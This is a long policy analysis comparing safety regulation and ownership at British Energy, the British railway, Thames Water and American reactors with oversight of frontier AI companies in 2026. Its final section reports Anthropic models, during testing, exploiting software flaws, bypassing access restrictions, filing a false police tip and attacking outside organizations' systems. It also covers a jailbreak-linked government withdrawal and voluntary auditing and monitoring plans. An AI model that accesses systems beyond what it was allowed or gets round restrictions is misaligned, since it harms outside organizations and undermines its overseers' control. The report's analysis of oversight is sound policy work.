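An unexpected shutdown at British Energy's Torness station that year reduced the company's income further. By the end of August it had £78 million in cash, probably too little to pay September's bills, and on 5 September it asked the government for help (National Audit Office, *The restructuring of British Energy*, 2006). The prospect of losing income gives owners a reason to prevent breakdowns, but if a company is already short of money, the loss can leave it unable to pay for the repairs that would prevent the next one.

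By then, the company's shares were worth only £307 million, so by the formula above its shareholders would have borne at most that much of the cost of an accident, however large. The company also had more than £4 billion of liabilities for spent fuel and for dismantling its stations.

The government could not simply let the company close. There was not enough capacity to store and reprocess the spent fuel, so the reactors would have had to stay fuelled for many years, and someone would have had to keep them safe. The inspectorate worried that insolvency would damage morale, drive away staff and make the company harder to regulate. Ministers therefore took over much of the cost of spent fuel and guaranteed the fund for dismantling the stations. In March 2004 they estimated the net cost of the rescue at £2.8 billion, although rising electricity prices later improved the outlook for taxpayers.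 Creditors received 97.5% of the restructured company, and the old shareholders' stake lost 87% of its value. British Energy also had to build a cash reserve, initially £490 million, before it could pay dividends again.

There is little evidence on whether the crisis made the reactors less safe. In August 2004 the chairman said that industrial safety had declined slightly over the past year (The Electricity Forum, *British Energy says safety slipped last year*). Industrial safety usually means injuries to workers, so the decline is weak evidence about the reactors. The engineering firm Arup assessed the company's equipment in 2003 and then managed a four-year investment programme at the power stations (Arup, *British Energy Performance Improvement Programme*). The stations evidently needed work, but some of that need may have predated the crisis.

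### Repairs at a plant about to close

Hausman's warning that owners may skip repairs at a plant near closure applies even to owners with plenty of money. Suppose a $10 million repair would lower the probability of a 100-day outage by two percentage points in every remaining year. At the earlier estimate of $1.27 million in lost profit per day, the repair would save about $2.5 million a year on average and pay for itself in about four years, ignoring interest. An owner whose plant had 20 years left would make the repair, but one whose plant had two years left would lose money on it, even though the danger to people living nearby is the same in both cases.

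No study seems to have tested whether owners neglect reactors they expect to close by comparing reactors in their last years with similar reactors that had longer to run. Looking only at the records of closed plants would be misleading, because neglect can also cause closure. For example, Northeast Utilities decided on economic grounds not to reopen Millstone's first reactor after the shutdown. A poor record before that decision would not show that the company had neglected the reactor because it expected to close it. A better test would compare the change in maintenance spending after an owner set a closing date with the change at similar plants that had no such date.

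The indirect evidence supports Hausman's concern. Savage concludes that some American transport companies in financial distress provided poor service in their last months. British nuclear inspectors told members of Parliament in 2000 that owners might put off dismantling old reactors because dismantling earns no income (edie, an environmental news site). But closing dates can change, as with the American plants now being restarted, and an owner who lets a plant run down may lose the chance to reopen it.

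### Thames Water's debts

Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, owed £19.81 billion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). That is about £1,240 for each of its 16 million customers, and £1.3 billion more than it owed six months earlier. Its pre-tax profit for those six months fell to £156 million, from £414 million a year earlier.

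Penalties for poor performance make the shortage worse. Members of Parliament call this a "doom loop" in the EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), and expect Thames Water to accrue more than £900 million in penalties over five years. That is about £180 million a year, more than its latest half-year profit.

Thames Water's main lenders have formed a consortium, London & Valley Water, to take the company over. They have offered £3.5 billion of new equity and would write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the Class A debt that makes up most of what the company owes. The government would receive a golden share, which would let it veto some of the other owners' decisions (Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026)). But the plan also includes more than £6.5 billion of new debt. If the company borrowed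 all of it and used none to repay old loans, it would owe about as much as it does now.

Thames Water's board supports the recapitalisation plan, but the economic regulator, Ofwat, had not decided on it by 2 December (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). The company has agreed with senior creditors to postpone repayment of debts due in 2027 to March 2028, and a court will consider that agreement on 13 January (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*).

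The lenders also want relief from fines. The Independent Water Commission thought such relief might be necessary to help a failing company improve, while the parliamentary committee objects that it would reward failure. A fine can reduce the money available for repairs, but if regulators forgive it, other owners learn that they can borrow heavily and still escape punishment. The committee would prefer special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator keeps the service running while the company's finances are reorganized. Investors could then bear losses while repairs continued.

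Debt probably doesn't fully explain Thames Water's poor performance. Three other English water companies also received the lowest pollution rating for 2025, and fines for bad service can cause financial trouble as well as result from it.

### State owners that starved their assets

The state water company in Buenos Aires is the clearest example of a public owner that underfunded its assets. It invested far too little to maintain its supply, and a change of owner brought in the missing money. British Rail's falling rate of rail renewal is a weaker example, because Railtrack did not reverse it.

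Public owners can also cut too many staff. BNFL was state-owned when workers falsified safety data for nuclear fuel pellets in the late 1990s. According to edie, Laurence Williams, the chief nuclear inspector, told members of Parliament in March 2000 that staff cuts, outsourcing and an overcomplicated management structure had created the conditions for the falsification. He said he had seen no significant difference in how public and private operators responded to regulation. He was worried about economic pressure to cut staff, whoever owned the company.

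His judgement is credible because he regulated both kinds of owner. But the government ran BNFL as a commercial business and was planning to sell part of it, so it is not a pure example of state ownership. Ministers preparing a company for sale have the same reason as a private owner to make its costs look low, and British Energy's predecessors cut their staff in the years before privatization.

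## Checking what the safety regulator could see and stop

In nearly all the cases so far, a safety regulator such as Laurence Williams's nuclear inspectorate oversaw the new owners, and the safety rules usually stayed the same or became stricter when ownership changed. A study of privatization therefore also measures the effects of the regulation that came with it.

Britain changed the railway's owner and its safety regime at the same time, so Evans's comparison with British Rail's trend measures their combined effect. If stricter inspection prevented some accidents, private ownership alone did worse than his figures suggest. The comparison of sold and unsold American reactors shows only how merchant owners behave while the NRC is inspecting them.

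The same problem affects research on other kinds of transport. According to the OECD report, governments that deregulated transport generally kept or strengthened their safety rules. Britain left its bus safety rules unchanged when it privatized and deregulated bus services in 1986, and it gave the vehicle inspectorate more resources beforehand. The United States tightened its standards for trucks after deregulating trucking. Evans found no evidence that railway reform had made safety worse, but he could not tell from his data how countries had prevented a decline.

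### A larger rail inspectorate

Britain's Railway Inspectorate dates back to 1840, but it was still a small body when the state owned the trains. It relied mainly on persuasion, presumably because governments expected a public railway to regulate itself. The OECD report gives its total staff, including those who were not inspectors:

| Date | Railway Inspectorate staff |
|---|---|
| December 1982 | 35 |
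| December 1988 | 31 |
| March 1994, just before Railtrack took over the track | 71 |
| March 1997 | 85 |
| March 2000, after Ladbroke Grove | 108 |
| March 2002, after Hatfield | 186 |
| March 2006 | About 200 |

The inspectorate more than doubled between 1988 and 1994, partly because of serious accidents in the late 1980s and partly to prepare for privatization. It grew fastest after the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield crashes, and Evans suggests that the government may have been too slow to add staff. He thinks restructuring caused most of the overall increase. Inspectors had many more companies to supervise, and these companies changed more often and produced far more documents to check. Since much of this work was new, scrutiny of the track did not necessarily increase sixfold when staff numbers did.

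The timing makes it hard to credit the inspectors with the private railway's good record. The rate of fatal personal accidents was below British Rail's trend in each of the nine years after privatization, including the years when the inspectorate had fewer than 90 staff. But the inspectorate was still more than twice as large in those years as in the 1980s, so closer supervision could still have contributed.

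### Safety cases and who approved them

A safety case, like the one ministers planned for the gas network, is an operator's written argument that it can run safely. It names who is responsible for each task. After accepting the safety case, the regulator checks whether the operator is doing what it promised.

This approach uses the operator's knowledge of its own equipment. It also covers management decisions made long before an accident and far from where it happens, which a rule about signals or rails might miss. But a company can describe a good procedure and carry it out badly. At Hatfield, for example, staff inspected the track every week but often could not see the top of the rail.

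Britain introduced safety cases for its railways at privatization. From 1994 to 2000 the inspectorate approved Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack approved those of the train operators. A separate directorate within Railtrack handled the operators' cases, to keep that work apart from the company's commercial business.

The arrangement might have been reasonable if Railtrack had stayed in the public sector for some years, as the government originally expected. But investors owned it from May 1996, and it was judging the safety of companies that paid it for access to the track. A strict decision could cost Railtrack income, and an operator could suspect it of using safety decisions to gain an advantage in a commercial dispute. Evans also cites an argument that Railtrack could impose only the legal minimum on other companies, whereas standards that track and train companies agreed on might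 be closer to the best level.

By 2000 the authorities had decided that a commercial company should not have this role. The inspectorate began approving the train operators' safety cases itself. Railtrack's safety directorate became a separate subsidiary, and in 2003 the independent industry body RSSB took over its standards work. The old arrangement was still in force when a Thames Trains driver passed the red signal at Ladbroke Grove, but that does not show that the inspectorate would have demanded better driver training under the new one.

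### Separating investigation from regulation

Under British Rail, the inspectorate investigated all serious accidents and published about eight reports a year. It published fewer after privatization, when the industry's own inquiries largely replaced its reports. The industry generally kept its findings private, so other companies and the public had less chance to learn from them.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch took over independent investigations in October 2005. In its first years it had about 45 staff and investigated about 45 accidents and near misses a year. Before then, the inspectorate had investigated accidents both to learn from them and to prepare possible prosecutions. The branch does not assign blame, which should make witnesses more willing to admit mistakes. A separate investigator can also criticize the regulator, whose decisions may have contributed to an accident.

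The inspectorate had long defended the old system by arguing that a regulator that investigates accidents can quickly turn its findings into new rules. Evans could not tell from accident data which system works better. The leak of the draft Amagasaki report to JR West's president showed that legal separation does not guarantee independence.

In 2006 the government moved the safety inspectors into the economic regulator of Railtrack's successor, although Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove inquiry had supported keeping safety and economic regulation apart because "their functions are fundamentally different". Ministers said they wanted a simpler structure and gave no reason of principle. A combined regulator can weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit, but it may also find it easier to trade some safety for lower costs.

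### What American nuclear inspectors can see and stop

NRC inspectors are based at every nuclear site and examine equipment and records almost continuously. Since 2000 the agency has concentrated these inspections on the parts of a plant that matter most to safety. It grades most problems by colour, from green for very low risk through white and yellow to red. More serious findings lead to further inspections, in which inspectors look for the root cause and check whether the owner's remedy is adequate. The agency can shut down a plant that breaches its licence and poses an undue risk to the public.

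Owners also send the NRC quarterly performance figures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and on-site inspectors verify them. The agency sends a special team if an event makes damage to the reactor core about ten times as likely, and larger teams if it makes damage 100 or 1,000 times as likely.

Regular inspection gives owners a financial reason to maintain standby equipment. In the earlier example, repairing an idle emergency pump was worth about $127,000 to an owner who expected a 10% chance that someone would find the fault and force a shutdown. If inspectors raised that chance to 50%, the repair would be worth about $635,000.

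The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results for 2001–05. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), counts more than 4,000 inspection findings, about 97% of them green. One green finding, for example, was that a worker had not worn the proper radiation detector. Only 12 findings were yellow or red. The NRC increased its oversight of 79 of the 103 reactors for at least part of the period, and placed five under the closest supervision that still allowed them to run.

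Even inspectors on site can miss a serious fault. In March 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel, where corrosion had eaten into one of the barriers that prevent a release of radiation. The NRC changed its procedures afterwards, but GAO still found it slow to spot the early signs of a plant in decline. One reason was that the agency regarded safety culture as a matter for the owner and had been reluctant to assess it. Safety culture here means whether a plant's managers and staff give safety problems the attention they deserve.

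### When the NRC hesitated

The NRC's critics complain more about its enforcement than about its rules. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2013* (Lochbaum 2014), a report for the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, says the NRC's enforcement is not timely, consistent or effective, and that reviews of reactor incidents seldom attribute the incidents to a lack of regulations.

The owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina had to complete safety improvements by the end of 2012. It asked for two more years, but the NRC refused in January 2013 because the risk was too high. Six months later, the NRC set a deadline of November 2016, almost two years after the date it had rejected.

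Lochbaum also objects that the NRC let the Diablo Canyon plant in California keep running with unresolved weaknesses in its earthquake protection, although it had shut several other nuclear facilities over similar problems. But it kept the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska closed until the owner corrected known faults. Lochbaum takes this as evidence that the NRC can enforce its rules but does so inconsistently. He accepts that the agency does its job well much of the time, and that near misses have declined over three decades.

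None of these three plants was among the 48 reactors that utilities sold, so the cases are not evidence that the NRC was especially lenient towards merchant owners. They do show that a known fault may not lead to a shutdown, which weakens the financial case for repairing it.

The NRC missed inspections in 2025, which reduced its chance of finding faults. In 2026 it changed how it screens findings, which could affect how it acts on them or might only save time. Davis and Wolfram's figures are too old to show how merchant owners behave under the current system.

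### Reactor owners who inspect each other

American reactor owners also have a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a utility's chief executive called each reactor owner "a hostage of every other licensee". A serious accident at one company could lead the government to close every company's nuclear plants, because there are other ways to generate electricity. Vicki Bier, lead author of the NRC's 2001 study of deregulation, told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that a single serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry.

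The owners of the nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect their plants and train their staff. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how INPO puts pressure on poor performers. Its reviewers visit a plant and report to the owner's chief executive in front of the company's managers. At an annual meeting, all the chief executives see how every company's plants rank. One of them called this "management by embarrassment". By August 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, an average of over 16 per plant.

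INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but the wording became cautious because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive said this made discussions more candid, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether INPO is strict enough.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, its reviewers found managers unwilling to enforce proper standards, and again found serious problems when they returned a year later. INPO's president wrote to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, with little effect. Finally, a panel from other companies criticized the senior managers so harshly that the owner's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety improved.

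Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major part in the industry's improvement since Three Mile Island, but its influence is hard to separate from the NRC's. In 1987, for example, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, so the plant was earning nothing while its owner was under pressure from its peers.

Competition could weaken this mutual supervision if companies become less willing to share what they know. Contributions to the electricity industry's joint research institute fell by almost a third between 1994 and 1996, though its nuclear programme was probably affected less. But owners with more reactors have more to lose from an accident elsewhere, so the consolidation that followed the sales may have strengthened owners' interest in each other's safety.

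Taylor and Wolak also warn that market prices can give owners a reason to delay a shutdown. In the summer of 2011, the wholesale price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sold all its output at that price would earn almost $3 million an hour above its running costs. An owner who suspected a fault would have a strong incentive to wait until prices fell before shutting the reactor down. A price-regulated utility would gain much less by waiting.

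### Are public owners harder to regulate?

A regulator's penalties may have less effect on a public owner than on a private one. A fine on a city's water department takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect, and closing the department is rarely realistic. Its managers may also need politicians to approve higher charges to pay for improvements. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, therefore predicted that public bodies would break environmental rules more often than private firms and that regulators would punish them less.

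They tested this on 3,102 American power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act, using records from 2000 to 2011. They also studied violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act in 2010–13 at 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. Their regressions controlled for state, year, past violations, facility size, local income, poverty and unemployment, and, for water utilities, the source of the water.

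| Outcome | Public owners compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a high-priority air pollution violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for an air pollution violation | About 1% less likely | No |
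| A financial penalty for an air pollution violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement for a drinking-water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

Most of these differences are small in absolute terms. A public water utility would commit roughly one extra health violation every 50 years, and one extra testing or reporting violation every five or six years. The evidence that public owners break the rules more often is fairly consistent, but the evidence that regulators punish them less comes mainly from fines for air pollution. Konisky and Teodoro give weight to the drinking-water enforcement result because their data cover nearly every regulated facility, but chance could still have produced the difference (*p* = 0.18).

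The study is also limited as evidence about privatization because it compares facilities with different owners in the same years and does not follow any facility through a sale. Public bodies may run the plants and serve the areas that private firms do not want, and the study's controls may only partly account for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The violations do not measure the risk of a major accident either.

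Even so, the results give reason to doubt that public ownership can replace an outside regulator. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) adds that privatization is not the only remedy, since governments could also give public bodies stronger incentives and more help to comply. Regulators do sometimes act firmly against public owners. For example, the NRC kept Fort Calhoun closed when it belonged to a public power district.

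### Preparing a regulator for new owners

In the NRC's 2001 study, Bier and colleagues compared how three regulators prepared for economic reform. They reviewed published research on American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power, and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives. They did no statistical analysis and deliberately looked for harmful effects, so the study is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

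The Federal Aviation Administration was badly prepared for airline deregulation. It lost about a fifth of its inspectors in the following years, while traffic and the number of airlines were growing. Many established airlines had followed internal rules stricter than the law required, and some then relaxed or dropped those rules. The agency relied heavily on paperwork, so it was slow to discover poor maintenance. According to some accounts, weak oversight contributed to accidents such as the 1982 Air Florida crash in Washington.

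Before privatization, in 1995 and early 1996, Britain's nuclear inspectorate added some staff and made about 50 inspections to compare the existing organizations with the planned ones. It required each company to describe its management structure and resources in its safety case, a collection of documents that the company adds to whenever it changes the plant or organization. The inspectorate also made the companies explain how they would stay safe during and after the transition, and tested their emergency plans in four exercises.

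These checks did not prevent the staff cuts at British Energy. The companies had proposed no overall reductions when the inspectorate approved their new licences, and the inspectorate chose not to set a minimum staffing level in advance. The cuts began almost immediately after privatization. The inspectorate later added a licence condition requiring companies to get its approval before making major changes such as large staff cuts. America's railway regulator also proposed reviewing the safety plans for mergers in advance.

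Bier and colleagues warn against crediting deregulation with the good safety records that followed. Aviation technology was improving anyway, and the freight railways had recovered financially while facing more safety inspections. In Britain, subsidies protected the nuclear industry for some years, and without them the staff cuts might have been deeper.

### Which powers the good results depended on

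The regulator's power to close a plant probably mattered most for the American reactors. Without it, merchant owners would have had much less financial reason to repair standby equipment. This is an inference from the owners' incentives, because no study compares merchant owners whose regulator could close their plants with similar owners whose regulator could not.

That power is of little use if the regulator does not know which equipment is dangerous. Before Hatfield, the Health and Safety Executive could order Railtrack to replace track but did not know which rails were most likely to derail a train. Inspectors who work at a plant every day have a better chance of finding a particular fault, although Davis-Besse shows they can miss a large one.

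The main evidence for requiring advance approval of staff cuts comes from British Energy. Inspectors who examined the company before its sale could not see cuts it had not yet proposed, and by the 1999 audit many experienced people had left. An approval rule would have let the inspectorate question the cuts earlier, though nobody can say how many it would have refused.

The evidence that hiring more staff at the regulator makes an industry safer is weak. Airline safety generally kept improving after the aviation agency lost inspectors. The NRC's staff fell from more than 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000, while American reactors were becoming more reliable. Extra inspectors may matter most when an industry has many inexperienced companies or is changing quickly, as Britain's railway was in the 1990s, but none of these studies measured that effect separately.

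## Comparing frontier AI companies with railways and reactors

The evidence from railways and reactors is most useful where officials counted accidents the same way for years, breakdowns cost the owner money, and a regulator could close the plant. It is also more useful where the owner could afford repairs and the equipment changed slowly enough for researchers to study it. Frontier AI companies met few of these conditions in December 2026.

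| Condition | Britain's railway | American reactors | Frontier AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of incidents | Official accident records, back to 1967 in Evans's study | Event reports, which the NRC weighs by severity | Mostly whatever each company looks for and publishes |
| Denominator | Train-kilometres | Reactor-years | None agreed |
| Cost of a failure to the owner | Compensation for delays | About $1.3 million a day for a large plant | Depends largely on how customers and officials react |
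| Safety regulator | Can order work on the track | Inspects on site and can close a plant | No federal equivalent; voluntary reviews and export controls |
| Owner's finances | Railtrack became insolvent | Mostly sound | Anthropic has ample cash; OpenAI runs at a loss |
| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Months |

### Counting AI incidents

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

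Most of the delay was in detection. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so the call to the police must have come less than three weeks after the discovery. The tip did little harm, but a count of AI incidents at the end of August would have missed it.

Anthropic published its own account two days after telling the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples of four kinds of behaviour:

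- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's web access.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organizations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't check the company's judgement without that information. For reactors, by contrast, the NRC's own staff calculate how close each event came to damaging the core.

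More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. After a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). A wider search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The rate was about one affected organization per 47,000 test runs in the first review and about one case per 120 million transcripts in the second, which is about 2,500 times lower for the same company and much the same kind of event.

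The rate per cybersecurity test is probably the better measure of how well Anthropic contains its tests, because most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the model little opportunity to attack anything. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, and counting each run as an incident would raise the total.

Comparing companies would be even harder. Anthropic found these cases because it looked for them, and a company that looked less would have fewer on record. Elvik made the same point about transport companies that report many incidents.

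A legal duty to report would reduce this problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to report some serious incidents, though a false tip that ended up as spam would probably not qualify. A proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents, according to Tech Policy Press. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate.

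### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Merchant generators have a reason to prevent breakdowns because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The closest AI equivalent to such a shutdown so far began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026)). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

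The government's letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon had reportedly shown the administration a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China could gain access.

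Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the government has not published its evidence. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, so the order apparently led to some change in the product. But the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's dealings with the Defense Department. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate but thinks this history gives little reason to trust the administration's motives.

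The models were unavailable for about 19 days, close to the 21 days of a typical reactor outage. An outage of that length would cost the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $24 million. No comparable figure for Anthropic's lost sales seems to be public. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that, in a bad outcome, Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion after 90 days, and raised that estimate towards $720 billion once the government lifted the ban. Its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These forecasts suggest that investors had far more at stake than a few weeks of sales. Anthropic later warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

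A large loss makes an owner more careful only if care makes the loss less likely. Suppose that a withdrawal would cost a company *K*, and that safety work lowers the probability of a withdrawal from *p₀* to *p₁*. The work is then worth

*(p₀ − p₁) × K*

to the company. If *K* is $500 million (an invented figure) and the work lowers the probability from 10% to 4%, it is worth $30 million. If officials are just as likely to act either way, it is worth nothing, however large *K* is.

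The NRC's published rules give a reactor owner a fair idea of which faults could close the plant, but Anthropic had no such guide. It says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that essentially no company could release a new frontier model if officials applied the June standard to everyone. If that is true, more safety work could lower the risk of an order but never remove it. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can lose income without any known failure. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and officials did not clear a broad release until about 8 July.

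By contrast, some failures cost the company little. The attacks on outside organizations happened during tests, so they did not interrupt sales, and no order like June's seems to have followed. A company can neglect the barriers around a test, like a reactor's idle emergency pump, at no immediate cost unless an inspector checks them or an incident damages its reputation.

### What federal officials can inspect and order

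Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that relied on voluntary cooperation. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had to develop tests for deciding which models count as frontier models. The agencies then had to design a framework under which developers could submit those models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call (2026). The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order without a statute to support it.

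Export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, gave the government another route. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes June's order as the first known order of its kind under these powers. Conner argues that the controls, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the supposedly voluntary framework together amount to a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, had predicted this when the president signed the order.

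The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A secret standard is a poor substitute for a safety regulator because companies cannot plan to meet it, and nobody else can tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

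Even a well-run review before release would miss much of what went wrong in 2026. The incidents Anthropic disclosed took place during testing and internal use, some before the models went on sale. The June order also let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models inside the company.

Congress has given no federal agency NRC-like powers to station inspectors at an AI company without its consent, examine how it uses unreleased models, or order it to correct a known weakness in its tests. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Unlike the NRC's inspectors,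 these evaluators would need the company's permission to be there.

The most specific commitments come from the White House Accord, a nonbinding agreement that six companies signed in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

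| By the end of | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | A first compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) |

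The controls at least address the right problem. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor's value will depend on its access and independence. The government inspectors who audited British Energy in 1999 could tell the company to stop cutting jobs. An auditor hired by an AI company could only recommend a remedy and would depend on the company for its fee. Britain stopped letting Railtrack judge the safety of its own customers partly because of a similar conflict of interest. Peer reviewers have improved American reactors without legal powers, but they worked alongside a regulator that could close the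 plants.

### Are AI companies short of money?

Anthropic has plenty of cash. It has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed the prospectus for its flotation in October, according to Mowshowitz. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. British Energy, by contrast, had £78 million in cash when it asked the government for help.

Anthropic's shareholders also have a lot to lose. By the earlier formula, an accident could have cost British Energy's shareholders at most £307 million, while one at Anthropic could cost its shareholders up to about $1.1 trillion on FutureSearch's central forecast. Limited liability therefore weakens their incentive to prevent harm only when the harm would be catastrophic or when victims could not prove its cause.

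Anthropic's weak point is its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. British Energy had a similar but smaller problem with its fixed bill for fuel and reprocessing. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic, like British Energy, could have too little income to pay its bills.

OpenAI is closer to that position because it runs at a loss. Its losses come largely from spending on growth, which it can sustain as long as investors fund it. If they stopped, it would have to reduce spending quickly, and safety work that brings in no revenue would be easy to cut.

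Plenty of money would not guarantee safety either, since Northeast Utilities and British Energy both made risky cuts before their money ran out. The greater pressure on AI companies may come from their rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Managers who believe this have a reason to avoid delays even with $131 billion in the bank, much as Railtrack's managers had a reason to avoid slowing trains.

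### Fast-changing models and wider harm

Davis and Wolfram could follow the same reactors for up to 40 years, but an AI company may release a new model within months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model. By 12 June it had a successor, Mythos 5, which the government restricted. An analyst comparing an AI company's safety before and after a change of ownership would therefore be comparing different products, and could easily mistake the effect of a new model for the effect of a new owner.

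A clean record is also less informative when each model is in use only briefly. If twelve models were each used for six months without a disaster, the record would cover six model-years. By the 3/*N* rule, it would be compatible with a risk as high as one disaster every two years for each model. Even this calculation assumes that all twelve were equally dangerous, which is unlikely if each new model can do more than the last.

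The causes of failure are also less well understood in AI. Rail engineers know roughly how long a crack can grow before they should slow the trains, whereas AI developers have nothing as precise. The Next Web reports that in the summer's incidents, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. This wrong information does not seem to be the only reason the models attacked real systems. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

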